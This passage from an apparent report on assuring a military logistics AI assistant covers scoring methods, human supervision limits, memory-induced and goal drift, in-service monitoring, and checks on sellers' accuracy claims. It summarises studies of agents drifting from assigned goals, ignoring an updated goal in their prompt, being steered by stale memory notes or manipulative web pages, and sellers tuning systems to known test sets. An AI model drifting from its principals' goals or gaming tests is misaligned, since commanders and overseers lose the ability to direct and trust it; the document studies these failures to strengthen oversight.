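Richard and colleagues think AI judges are better suited to exploration and triage (choosing which runs people should read) than to certification, and the evidence supports this view. For the reassignment assistant, testers could divide the work among the methods as follows.

| Scoring method | What it can show | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Software rules applied to the full log | Whether the assistant read a forbidden source or sent a message too early | Acceptance, if the log records all the events concerned |
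| Calculation of fuel, loads and travel times | Whether the unit can carry out the move | Acceptance, once testers have checked the calculation against real moves |
| Planners who do not know which system made the plan | Whether the plan is sound | Acceptance, if the report also states how often they agreed |
| Comparison with one reference plan | Whether the assistant found a plan already known to be good | Exploration, unless only one plan is acceptable |
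| AI judge with a rubric | Which runs look suspicious | Exploration and triage |

The planners' time limits how many runs they can review. If three of them spend 20 minutes each on every run, 300 runs take 300 hours. The team could apply the rules and calculations to all 300 and give the planners only 60 runs chosen at random, which would take 60 hours, plus any that the judge flags. If the planners find no serious fault in the random runs, and each run uses a different scenario, the true rate of serious faults could still be about 5 per cent. That may be acceptable for an assistant that only advises. The flagged runs help to find faults, but counting them would bias the estimated rate because the judge did not choose them at random.

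Before trusting any of these scores, testers can try the scoring on cases where they already know the answer. They could score an assistant that does nothing, one that proposes every available unit, and one that plans well but reads a forbidden database. They could also have experienced staff officers solve the same problems through the same interface. If the scoring passes any of the three assistants or fails most of the officers, it does not measure the ability to plan within the rules. An AI judge would also have to find forbidden steps that testers had planted in real trajectories, and give the same verdicts after the testers reworded the rubric. If a judge did this about as well as a second panel of planners, on several assistants and without favouring any, there would be a good case for letting it replace some of the planners in acceptance tests.

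## Can a human supervisor be counted as a safeguard?

However carefully testers score the reassignment assistant, some of its proposals will be bad, and armed forces usually answer that a human will catch them. Officials promise this for Agent Network and for Army Cyber Command's agents, and Directive 3000.09 has a category for weapons whose operator can step in. An assurance case that relies on such a promise treats the officer as a safety device. Engineers would therefore need to know how many bad proposals the officer stops, and how quickly, just as they can measure the current at which a fuse blows.

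### Four conditions

Suppose the assistant proposes sending the only reserve company away from the river crossing. To prevent this, an officer has to notice the proposal among dozens of others and understand that there is no other reserve, which the screen may not show. The officer also needs the authority to refuse, and must do so before the company is too far away to return.

If officers met each of the four conditions in nine cases out of ten, given that they had met the ones before it, they would prevent the harm in 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of cases. Richard and colleagues add that supervisors need an up-to-date idea of what the system is doing and a manageable number of things to watch. In the research they reviewed on remote supervision of vehicles or robots, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, and often mattered more than experience.

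An officer can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand, by monitoring the agent with the power to veto (as in the version that acts unless stopped), or by reviewing its actions afterwards. In a later review, the officer can only repair the damage and prevent a repeat. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly separates auditing an agent after the fact from monitoring it in real time and from steering it. Officials may call any of these a human in the loop, even Army Cyber Command's daily check-ins, which may be mostly review afterwards.

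Software developers already supervise agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They put most of their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and review afterwards. One found that correcting an agent halfway through a task did not work, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Although the developers used agents often and knew that agents make mistakes, some took shortcuts in review, assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed.

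### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis published in 2014, before language models. It combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that compared different degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that ranges from −1 to +1.

| What changed as the degree of automation rose | Experiments | Average tau |
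|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Tau shows how consistently a result rises or falls, not by how much. The workload figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More automation generally improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. This trade-off was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although the recovery figure seems to rest on only two experiments.

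All three versions of the reassignment assistant choose an action, so even the one that only advises is on the riskier side of this boundary. A more cautious product would list the idle units with their fuel figures and leave the choice to the officer. But the recovery results come from complete breakdowns, which are hard to overlook, whereas an assistant that confidently proposes a bad move gives the officer no obvious sign that it has failed.

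*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision without a warning. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained an error that the check did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

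Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking officers whether they are sure would reveal little. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

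Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. These are small numbers, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, an officer who has just caught a bad order may check the next order carefully but be less careful with the one after.

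Supervising the plan may work better than watching each action. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success in stopping a problematic action once it was visible did not improve to the same degree. Intervention also depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement. For the reassignment assistant, this would favour agreeing each morning which units it may move, and flagging any proposal that involves a reserve.

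### Soldiers and algorithms

Military experiments are scarcer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no alert came. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. They cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

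In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the task earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging evidence against the assumption that military haste and hierarchy must make officers credulous. But the cadets were volunteers who typically finished in 12 minutes, and they were not tested after a night of lost sleep or with other decisions waiting. The researchers also cannot prove that training made the difference.

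*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports keeping the final decision with a person. Pilots in the experiment responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did everything. Having a decision to make may have kept them attentive.

Human supervisors can also stop an agent from being misled. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator agent, on pages designed to manipulate users. They avoided the manipulation more often when supervising. They watched a playback of the agent's work and signalled disagreement with an action by skipping it. A military staff that skipped every doubtful order would likewise avoid many bad moves, but it would also fail to make some necessary ones.

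People can also contribute information the agent lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt to unexpected events among the benefits of human oversight. An officer who heard the commander change the plan twenty minutes ago can reject a move that looks right in the data. A better model could not make up for the missing information until somebody entered it into the system.

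### Sixty proposals an hour

All this assumes that the officer has time to review each proposal. If the assistant produces 60 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the work fills the time of three officers, leaving them none to answer a radio or brief the commander. If they send back 20 proposals for revision, they have 80 to review and need a fourth officer. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had the same problem, because they had to reread all of a corrected piece of code in case it contained new changes elsewhere.

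Richard and colleagues point out that in such a system the assistant's output sets the workload, not the size of the staff, so officers have the least time per proposal when the fighting is most intense. If the rate doubles to 120 proposals an hour for half an hour, three officers can review 30 of the 60 new proposals.

In the version that acts only after approval, the other 30 orders wait, the newest for half an hour. In the version that acts unless stopped within ten minutes, the officers are too far behind after seven minutes to finish reviewing a new order before it goes out. From then on, about half the orders go out unreviewed, even if the officers skip those that have already gone. Officers could avoid both the delay and the unreviewed orders by spending ninety seconds on each order, but then nobody knows whether they would still catch the errors.

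The division can reduce the load by reviewing selectively. If software checks clear 45 routine support moves, an officer can review the other 15 in 45 minutes and use the rest of the hour to check five of the 45 at random. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) passed much of their routine review to other agents and read the work themselves after several rounds, because in their experience agents and people catch different errors. But AI judges also make many mistakes, so testers would have to measure how many bad moves the software clears.

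### The same approval rate, twice

Richard and colleagues warn that the approval rate rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a routine. If officers approve 97 per cent of proposals, they appear to trust the assistant and still reject some, but a headquarters cannot treat that rate on its own as evidence that supervision works. In this invented example, two divisions have each received 1,000 proposals.

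| | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Share of bad proposals that officers reject | 80% | 2.6% |
| Share of good proposals that officers reject | 1% | 2.6% |
| Proposals approved | 974 | 974 |
| Bad orders sent | 4 | 97 |

Division A has a good assistant and attentive officers. In Division B, the assistant is five times worse and the officers reject proposals roughly at random. Officers in both divisions approve proposals at the same rate, but Division B sends about 24 times as many bad orders.

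Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it, which would help. Experienced planners who read the 26 rejections would agree with about 16 in Division A and three in Division B. Somebody would also have to recheck a random sample of approvals, or plant known errors, to find the bad orders that officers approved.

### Testing officers and assistant together

A test of the pair should begin by comparing the officers alone, the assistant alone and both together on the same kinds of problem. Peck reported that the agencies behind MYSTIC DEPOT want this comparison. Planners would judge each plan without knowing which arrangement produced it. The pair may well do worse on average than the assistant alone, if the officers reject good plans or delay them. The officers could still be worth having if they reject the rare plan that would lose a battle, so the testers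 should report serious errors separately from the average.

Next, the testers plant errors, such as an old fuel figure, a reserve that must not move, or a false report. They repeat the test at several workloads, perhaps 20, 60 and 120 proposals an hour, while the officers carry out their other duties. They would record three main results:

- **Detection:** the share of planted errors that officers stop.
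- **Time to intervene:** how long officers take to stop an error, compared with how long they have. A median of four minutes sounds safe with a ten-minute timer, but not if one intervention in five takes eleven.
- **Wrongful rejection:** the share of good proposals that officers refuse. Without it, a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score for detection.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers measures that testers could borrow, including the share of required actions the agent still completes, the number of times it interrupts its user, and the total time people spend intervening.

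To measure a detection rate of 80 per cent to within ten percentage points, testers need to plant about 62 errors at each workload. If they plant errors in 2 per cent of proposals, they need 3,100 proposals, which takes 52 hours at 60 an hour. Planting errors in 10 per cent cuts this to about ten hours, but officers who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they would in service. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. A sensible compromise would be to plant errors at a high rate with most crews and at a realistic rate with a few, to see how much the detection rate falls. Testers should spread the errors over several crews, because a test of 62 errors on one crew would mostly measure that crew's ability.

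The choice of planted errors also matters. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's proposals are bad and officers stop 80 per cent of the planted errors. Testers can conclude that only 0.4 per cent of proposals are bad and get through only if officers are as good at spotting the assistant's real mistakes as the planted ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of hidden errors that people fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, depending on the task. An old fuel figure that misleads the assistant may also mislead the officer, since both read it from the same feed. Testers should therefore plant copies of mistakes that the assistant has made.

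### From one crew to another

A detection rate measured at one headquarters may not hold at another where officers have less training, more proposals to read or less sleep. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because the system's behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. If they are right, that is a reason to test crews in realistic exercises, though each exercise covers only a few crews and situations.

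The result may not hold if the assistant improves, either. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a new model reduces bad proposals from 5 to 1 per cent, but the officers, who now rarely see one, stop 30 per cent of them instead of 80. Bad orders would fall only from 1 to 0.7 per cent of proposals. The division would still be better off, but by much less than one would expect from testing the model alone.

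Testers could decide whether an assurance case should include a figure for supervision by measuring how well six divisional crews detect errors, then using the result to predict how six other crews will do at a faster tempo and with errors the first six never saw. If the predictions held, a programme could subtract the errors its officers are expected to stop. Without such evidence, it is safer to make claims that do not depend on the officer. The fuel claim in the assurance case already does this, because it is based on the moves the assistant proposes rather than the ones an officer approves. For the reserve at the river crossing, the scaffold could block any order to move it, whether or not anyone is watching the screen.

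## Does test evidence stay valid once the system is in service?

Test results describe the reassignment assistant as it was on the day of the test. A division may then use it for months, during which the system can change in ways that nobody tested and that the official records may not show.

### How a tested system changes

An update is the easiest change to notice. The seller replaces the model or the division rewrites the prompts, and the version number changes. Software teams already routinely repeat the old tests after an update.

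The assistant also gains connections over time. When another brigade joins the division, its transport feed adds a source, and an ally's planning agent may start exchanging summaries with the assistant. Integration testers normally assume that they know a system's connections before it enters service. Richard and colleagues describe how a coalition can undermine this assumption. A new member's system brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and its arrival makes the certified list of connections out of date. The software should therefore restrict and record such additions.

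Memory is harder to track. Suppose that in the assistant's first week, the staff are hurrying to get units across a ford before it floods. They accept four moves that leave little fuel to spare, and the assistant stores the note "This staff prefers speed to fuel reserves," which remains in memory after the flood has passed.

| | Day 1 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model, prompts and tools | As tested | As tested |
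| Notes in memory | None | 600, including the one about speed |
| Fuel reserve in a typical proposal | 20% | 8% |

An engineer who checked the version and the components would find no changes, although the assistant now plans with less than half the fuel reserve. Richard and colleagues point out that current practice does not prompt a retest in such a case. They also warn that a system may mix its own inferences with observations when it hands over to the next watch officer, who then cannot tell them apart. Deleting the notes every night would restore the system that the testers saw, but it would also remove the memory that the division wanted.

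### What old notes do to an agent

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar fault in civilian work. In each of 105 scenarios, an agent had to choose a software tool's settings for a professional task, in fields such as healthcare and finance. Its memory held five or six notes about the user's private life, which were either neutral or showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For example, one user liked to skim novels, which should not lead the agent to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

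Compared with having no memory, the eight models worsened 5 to 12 per cent of the critical settings when given neutral notes and 38 to 83 per cent when given notes that showed a trait. The effect persisted with three widely used memory programs, which often dropped the context and stored the preference as a general rule, much like the invented note about speed.

These rates are a worst case, because the researchers had a language model revise the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. When they tested the same notes in scenarios that shared none of the notes' key terms, the effect kept 85 per cent of its size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. They tested the settings of a given tool, not the choice of tool, and did not estimate how often such notes occur in practice. The experiment still shows that notes alone can change what an agent does.

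A note can also be correct when the agent stores it and wrong later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 everyday scenarios in which a new remark makes an older one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later. The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of them correctly.

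| Question | New remark about the same fact | New remark about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for help that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The middle row matters most for a headquarters, because officers' requests are full of assumptions. An officer who asks for the fastest route over the eastern bridge assumes the bridge is still standing. Newer models may do better, and military reports are more formal than chat. But better search alone would not solve the problem. With LightMem, a memory program, the search found the new fact for 77.5 per cent of the questions based on the old one, and 99 per cent of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

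### New priorities or drift?

Suppose the commander wants to hold the river crossing, and for two weeks the assistant keeps a reserve there. Then it proposes sending the reserve to repair the airfield. The assistant may be adapting correctly to a new intelligence report that the enemy has left the river, or hundreds of messages about the airfield may have led it to treat the airfield as the goal. Richard and colleagues point out that the two cases look identical from outside. Lower headquarters then change their own plans to match, which spreads the uncertainty.

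Testers could replay the run without the intelligence report. If the assistant then keeps the reserve at the river, the report probably caused the change, though someone still has to judge whether the report was a good enough reason for it.

Researchers have mostly studied *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, in laboratory experiments. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund, with 20 runs of each set-up. The agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. News articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to switch.

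The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. With a simple prompt, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. A division that checked only the assistant's orders could similarly miss the assistant's failure to send a reserve back to the river.

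Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Under the same kind of pressure, newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. If a division installs a better model but keeps the old one's records, the new model could therefore inherit the old one's mistakes.

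Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. If a commander's intent changed overnight, an assistant that behaved this way might keep following the previous day's intent. Each experiment used only ten runs. A smaller trial in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of inherited records depends heavily on the setting.

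Asking the agent what its goal is may not show whether it is pursuing that goal. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers largely matched their behaviour, but several of the newer models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

### Ways to keep evidence current

The simplest remedy is a list of events that require a retest. Each event should invalidate only the evidence it affects, because a division that repeated every test after every change could rarely use the assistant. Part of the list might look like this.

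| Event | Evidence that lapses | What the division does |
|---|---|---|
| The seller replaces the model | All results that depend on the model | Repeats the bench test with the current memory, then holds a short exercise |
| A new tool or partner agent connects | Results on false reports and handovers | Tests the new connection and the ones it affects |
| Memory holds more days of notes than in the test | Results from runs with fewer notes | Repeats the planning problems with a copy of the current memory |
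| Behaviour leaves its normal range | None until someone finds the cause | Investigates within a day |

The last event is the hardest to define. Richard and colleagues think one of the main unsolved problems is how much a system's behaviour must change before a division should retest it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it.

A *frozen copy* of the system, kept exactly as tested with the same model, settings and starting memory, helps testers detect such changes. They regularly give it a sample of the reports the fielded assistant has received and compare the two sets of proposals. They should run the copy twice to allow for variation between runs. If the copy's two runs differ on 10 problems out of 100, but the copy and the fielded assistant differ on 25, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

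Planners then need to read only the 25 cases. In some of them the fielded assistant will be right, perhaps because it has a note that a bridge is down. The comparison has limits, because the copy may request a source that nobody recorded. It also depends on the seller keeping the old version available if the model runs on the seller's machines.

Monitoring tool use takes even less work, because nobody has to judge the proposals. Testers record how the assistant's requests are divided among its sources in normal weeks, then look for later weeks that differ. They can measure the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is the mean of Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) and Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*), where *p*, *q* and *m* are each source's shares in *P*, *Q* and *M*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no sources in common.

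Suppose that status reports rise from 50 to 60 per cent of requests, fuel falls from 30 to 10 per cent, transport rises from 15 to 25 per cent, and spare parts stay at 5 per cent. The divergence is only 0.05, although the share of fuel requests has fallen by two-thirds. Testers therefore have to compare the divergence with the usual variation between weeks. The change may also be harmless, for example if the fuel feed was down.

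Dabas and colleagues found that their agents used the right tool with the wrong settings. Counting requests would miss this fault, so the log should also include the settings. Some monitors keep recalculating what is normal from recent data. Richard and colleagues warn that a slow decline can then go unnoticed, so testers also need a fixed baseline.

To find out why behaviour has changed, testers need the system's memory to record its sources. Each note should include its date, its origin and whether it is an observation or an inference. Testers could then see that the assistant inferred the note about speed from four decisions made before a flood. They could remove only that note and check whether the fuel reserves return to 20 per cent. If they do, the correction must also reach every summary and partner agent that copied the note. Richard and colleagues report that systems in use rarely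 record where their notes come from.

Software can also check old notes whenever new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides whether each affected note is still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini as the model, it raised the share of correct answers from 8.7 to 68 per cent. It rejected most outdated assumptions but succeeded less than half the time when a request for help depended on a new fact. Simpler defences also fell short in tests by Dabas and colleagues. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its rate of worse settings from 50 to 33 per cent, but the rate with neutral notes was 7 per cent.

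For planned updates, Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from US medical-device regulation, which uses *predetermined change control plans* to authorise a limited range of changes in advance. The assistant's plan might let the seller reword prompts as long as the new version still meets the 98 per cent fuel claim, but require a new decision before the assistant gets any tool that can send orders. Testers should compare each version with the one they originally tested. If they compare it only with the previous version and accept a loss of half a percentage point each time, six updates can lower performance by three percentage points. Such a plan does not cover memory unless it sets limits on that too.

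### How many missions reveal a decline

None of these methods directly shows whether the assistant still succeeds as often as it did in the test. For that, somebody has to judge its missions. To detect a fall in the success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the division needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

judged missions. This is the normal approximation for a one-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, the expression in square brackets is about 12.2, so *n* is about 150. The division would expect seven or eight failures if nothing had changed and 15 if the rate had fallen, and would raise the alarm at about 12.

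| Fall in success rate | Judged missions | Time at 20 a day | Time at two a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 22 | About a day | 11 months |
| 95% to 90% | 150 | Just over a week | More than 6 years |
| 95% to 93% | About 820 | 6 weeks | About 34 years |

Routine supply moves could provide 150 cases quickly, if planners have time to judge them. Decisions about the division's only reserve might come up twice a month, so the division would have replaced the assistant long before it had collected 150. The division cannot make up the shortfall with supply moves, because the assistant may still handle those well while it gets worse at protecting the reserve.

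The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that missions are independent and that the original 95 per cent is exact. If that figure came from a test of the same size, the division would need about 340 missions in each sample. Running a separate check every month would give the division a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

For rare missions, the division has to rely more on simulated problems, run with a copy of the assistant's current memory. It can also monitor for breaches of absolute rules, such as never moving the reserve without approval, because a single breach justifies an investigation.

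### What armed forces do now

Little is public about how armed forces monitor agents in service. In its February 2025 guidebook, DoD supports continuous validation of fielded learning systems. Richard and colleagues find that monitoring in general is more mature for changes in data than for changes in an agent's behaviour. They find no established method for setting a new baseline when behaviour changes without a new software release.

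One example from practice is the Army's 2026 trials of Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, security teams scan software continuously, both when they add it and while soldiers use it. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

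This shows that the Army can remove one suspect application quickly. But it was a security check, and Axios does not report whether the application used AI or what the investigators found. The same tools might not flag an assistant that plans with too little fuel, because it would use only permitted sources and send normal-looking orders.

### Who should own the expiry date

If a division may not notice a decline in time, its test evidence needs an expiry date. Testers could set one by giving copies of the assistant 0, 30, 60 and 90 days of a division's real notes and having each copy solve the same 500 problems. If results stayed within their normal range at 30 days but not at 60, the evidence should expire after 30 days of use. If results were still within that range at 90 days in several divisions, a longer period would be reasonable. Any event on the retest list would end the period early.

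The official who decided to field the assistant should be responsible for the date, because that official accepted the risk and can withdraw the permission. An independent test agency should propose it, because the seller and the programme office have reasons to prefer a late date and the commander may find any interruption inconvenient.

When the date passes, the software should reduce the assistant's permissions in steps, without waiting for busy staff to act. The version that acts unless stopped would start asking for approval. If there was still no new evidence after two weeks, it would only advise, and a notice on the screen would say that its test results had expired. The division would have to plan for the extra work, since officers would be approving or writing orders that the assistant used to send. It should also practise working without the assistant. In the Army's trials, some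 soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their new tablets.

During a battle, the owner should be able to extend the date once, for a few days and with a written reason. A second extension should need approval from someone more senior who does not depend on the assistant.

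## How can a buyer check a seller's capability claim?

An expiry date helps only if the evidence was sound, and the first evidence about a new product usually comes from its seller. Suppose a seller offers a division the reassignment assistant, promising "99% accurate planning". The seller may have tested the assistant on problems with six units and working feeds, let an officer correct the plans, and counted as accurate any that an employee found reasonable. The seller could report that figure honestly, but the division would learn very little from it about how well the assistant would plan for its own forty units.

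### From a slogan to a claim

The division and the seller first have to agree on what the claim means. Two independent teams of testers should be able to read it, run the same kind of test and agree on whether the assistant passed. Richard and colleagues warn that testing without a stated claim is unfocused and produces data that satisfies a process but does not help anyone judge the system. The claim for the assistant needs six details.

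| Detail | What the division writes into the claim |
|---|---|
| Task population | Reassignment problems drawn at random from the division's reports of the last two years, with up to forty units and up to a third of the logistics feeds down |
| Configuration | The model version, scaffold, prompts, tools, permissions and memory listed in the contract |
| Supervision setting | Acts after approval, with each proposal scored before an officer sees it |
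| Success measure | The unit can arrive on time with enough fuel and the right equipment, no protected reserve moves, and the log shows no forbidden step |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of proposals succeed |
| Expiry date | After 30 days of use, or at the first event that requires a retest |

Testers score the proposals before approval so that the officers' corrections do not count towards the assistant's accuracy.

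The success measure also has to cover problems for which the assistant proposes nothing. Out of 1,000 problems, an assistant might make proposals for only the 700 easiest and get 693 right, which is 99 per cent of its proposals but 69 per cent of the problems. The division could count every missing proposal as a failure, unless planners had agreed beforehand that no unit should move in that case.

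The measure should also apply to whole plans. A seller might count a plan's unit, route, fuel and start time as four separate answers. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 96 per cent of plans are right in all four.

### How many runs it takes to show 99 per cent

The simplest acceptance test allows no failures. If the assistant's true success rate is *R*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is *Rⁿ*. For a confidence level *C*, testers choose *n* so that an assistant with a success rate of only *R* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. This gives

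*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up. For 95 per cent confidence and a success rate of 99 per cent, *n* is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so the assistant needs 299 flawless runs. If the rules allow one failure, testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure, *n*(1 − *R*)*Rⁿ*⁻¹, and the test gets longer.

| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failure allowed | Runs with one failure allowed |
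|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test is fairer to a good product. An assistant that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and so fails a tenth as often as the claim allows, has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure and a 92 per cent chance of completing 473 with at most one. An assistant that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time will fail the 299-run test 19 times out of 20, so honest sellers should promise a somewhat lower success rate than they believe they can deliver.

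The division has to choose the rule before the test starts. If it plans for 299 flawless runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 runs, an assistant with a true success rate of 99 per cent passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Unlimited retakes are worse, since even five attempts give the same assistant a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of thirty problems may provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent runs, and 55 flawless runs support a claimed success rate of about 95 per cent, not 99. To test the 99 per cent claim, the division should therefore use 299 different problems, not all from the same week of the same exercise.

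The mix of problems in the test matters just as much. Suppose the assistant succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time when the feeds work and 90 per cent of the time when a third of them are down. If feeds are down in one problem out of ten, its overall success rate is 98.9 per cent, just short of the claim. In a test with the same mix, it has a 4 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If feeds are down in only one test problem out of a hundred, that chance rises to 55 per cent. The division can avoid under-representing failing feeds by drawing test problems at random from its own records, and by making a separate claim about performance when feeds fail and testing it with another 299 runs.

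In one public case, tests of an Air Force target-recognition program contradicted what developers had led people to expect. The program found only a quarter of the missile threats when the camera angle changed, and the mix of examples caused the discrepancy. There seems to be no similar public test of a seller's claim about a military agent.

### When simulation can supply the runs

No division can make 2,995 real moves to test a product, so most runs have to be simulated. This is reasonable if success depends on things a simulator calculates well, such as fuel, loads and travel times, and if the simulated reports are as late and incomplete as real ones. Testers also have to check the simulator's results against real moves.

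That comparison limits what the simulation can show. Suppose testers simulate 59 past moves and the simulator gets every outcome right. By the same formula, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is right at least 95 per cent of the time. Up to one in twenty simulated successes might still fail on a real road, and more simulated runs would not reduce that doubt. Even 299 matching moves would support a claim of somewhat less than 99 per cent about real moves, because testers must allow for the assistant's possible failures as well as the simulator's.

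A seller who promises 99.9 per cent reliability can prove it only for something the software calculates, such as whether the planned fuel covers the planned distance. That proof is still useful, as long as the contract limits the claim to such calculations. Simulation cannot provide the test runs needed to check claims about how tired officers supervise the assistant, or about tricks the enemy has not yet tried.

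### Problems the seller has not seen

A seller who knows the 299 problems can tune the assistant to them, so the government should write them and keep them secret. For example, planners could prepare 1,200 problems and split them at random into four sets of 300. The seller gets the first set for practice. The division uses the second for the acceptance test and the third for the first retest, and keeps the fourth in reserve in case somebody leaks a set.

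Random assignment of problems should make the practice and sealed sets about equally difficult. If the assistant solves 99 per cent of the practice problems and 91 per cent of the sealed ones, the seller has probably tuned it to the practice set. Planners also have to write new sets as missions change. If an unchanged open model scores 70 per cent on the old set and 60 per cent on the new one, the new set is harder, and the division should not treat the whole of any drop in the assistant's score as a loss of capability.

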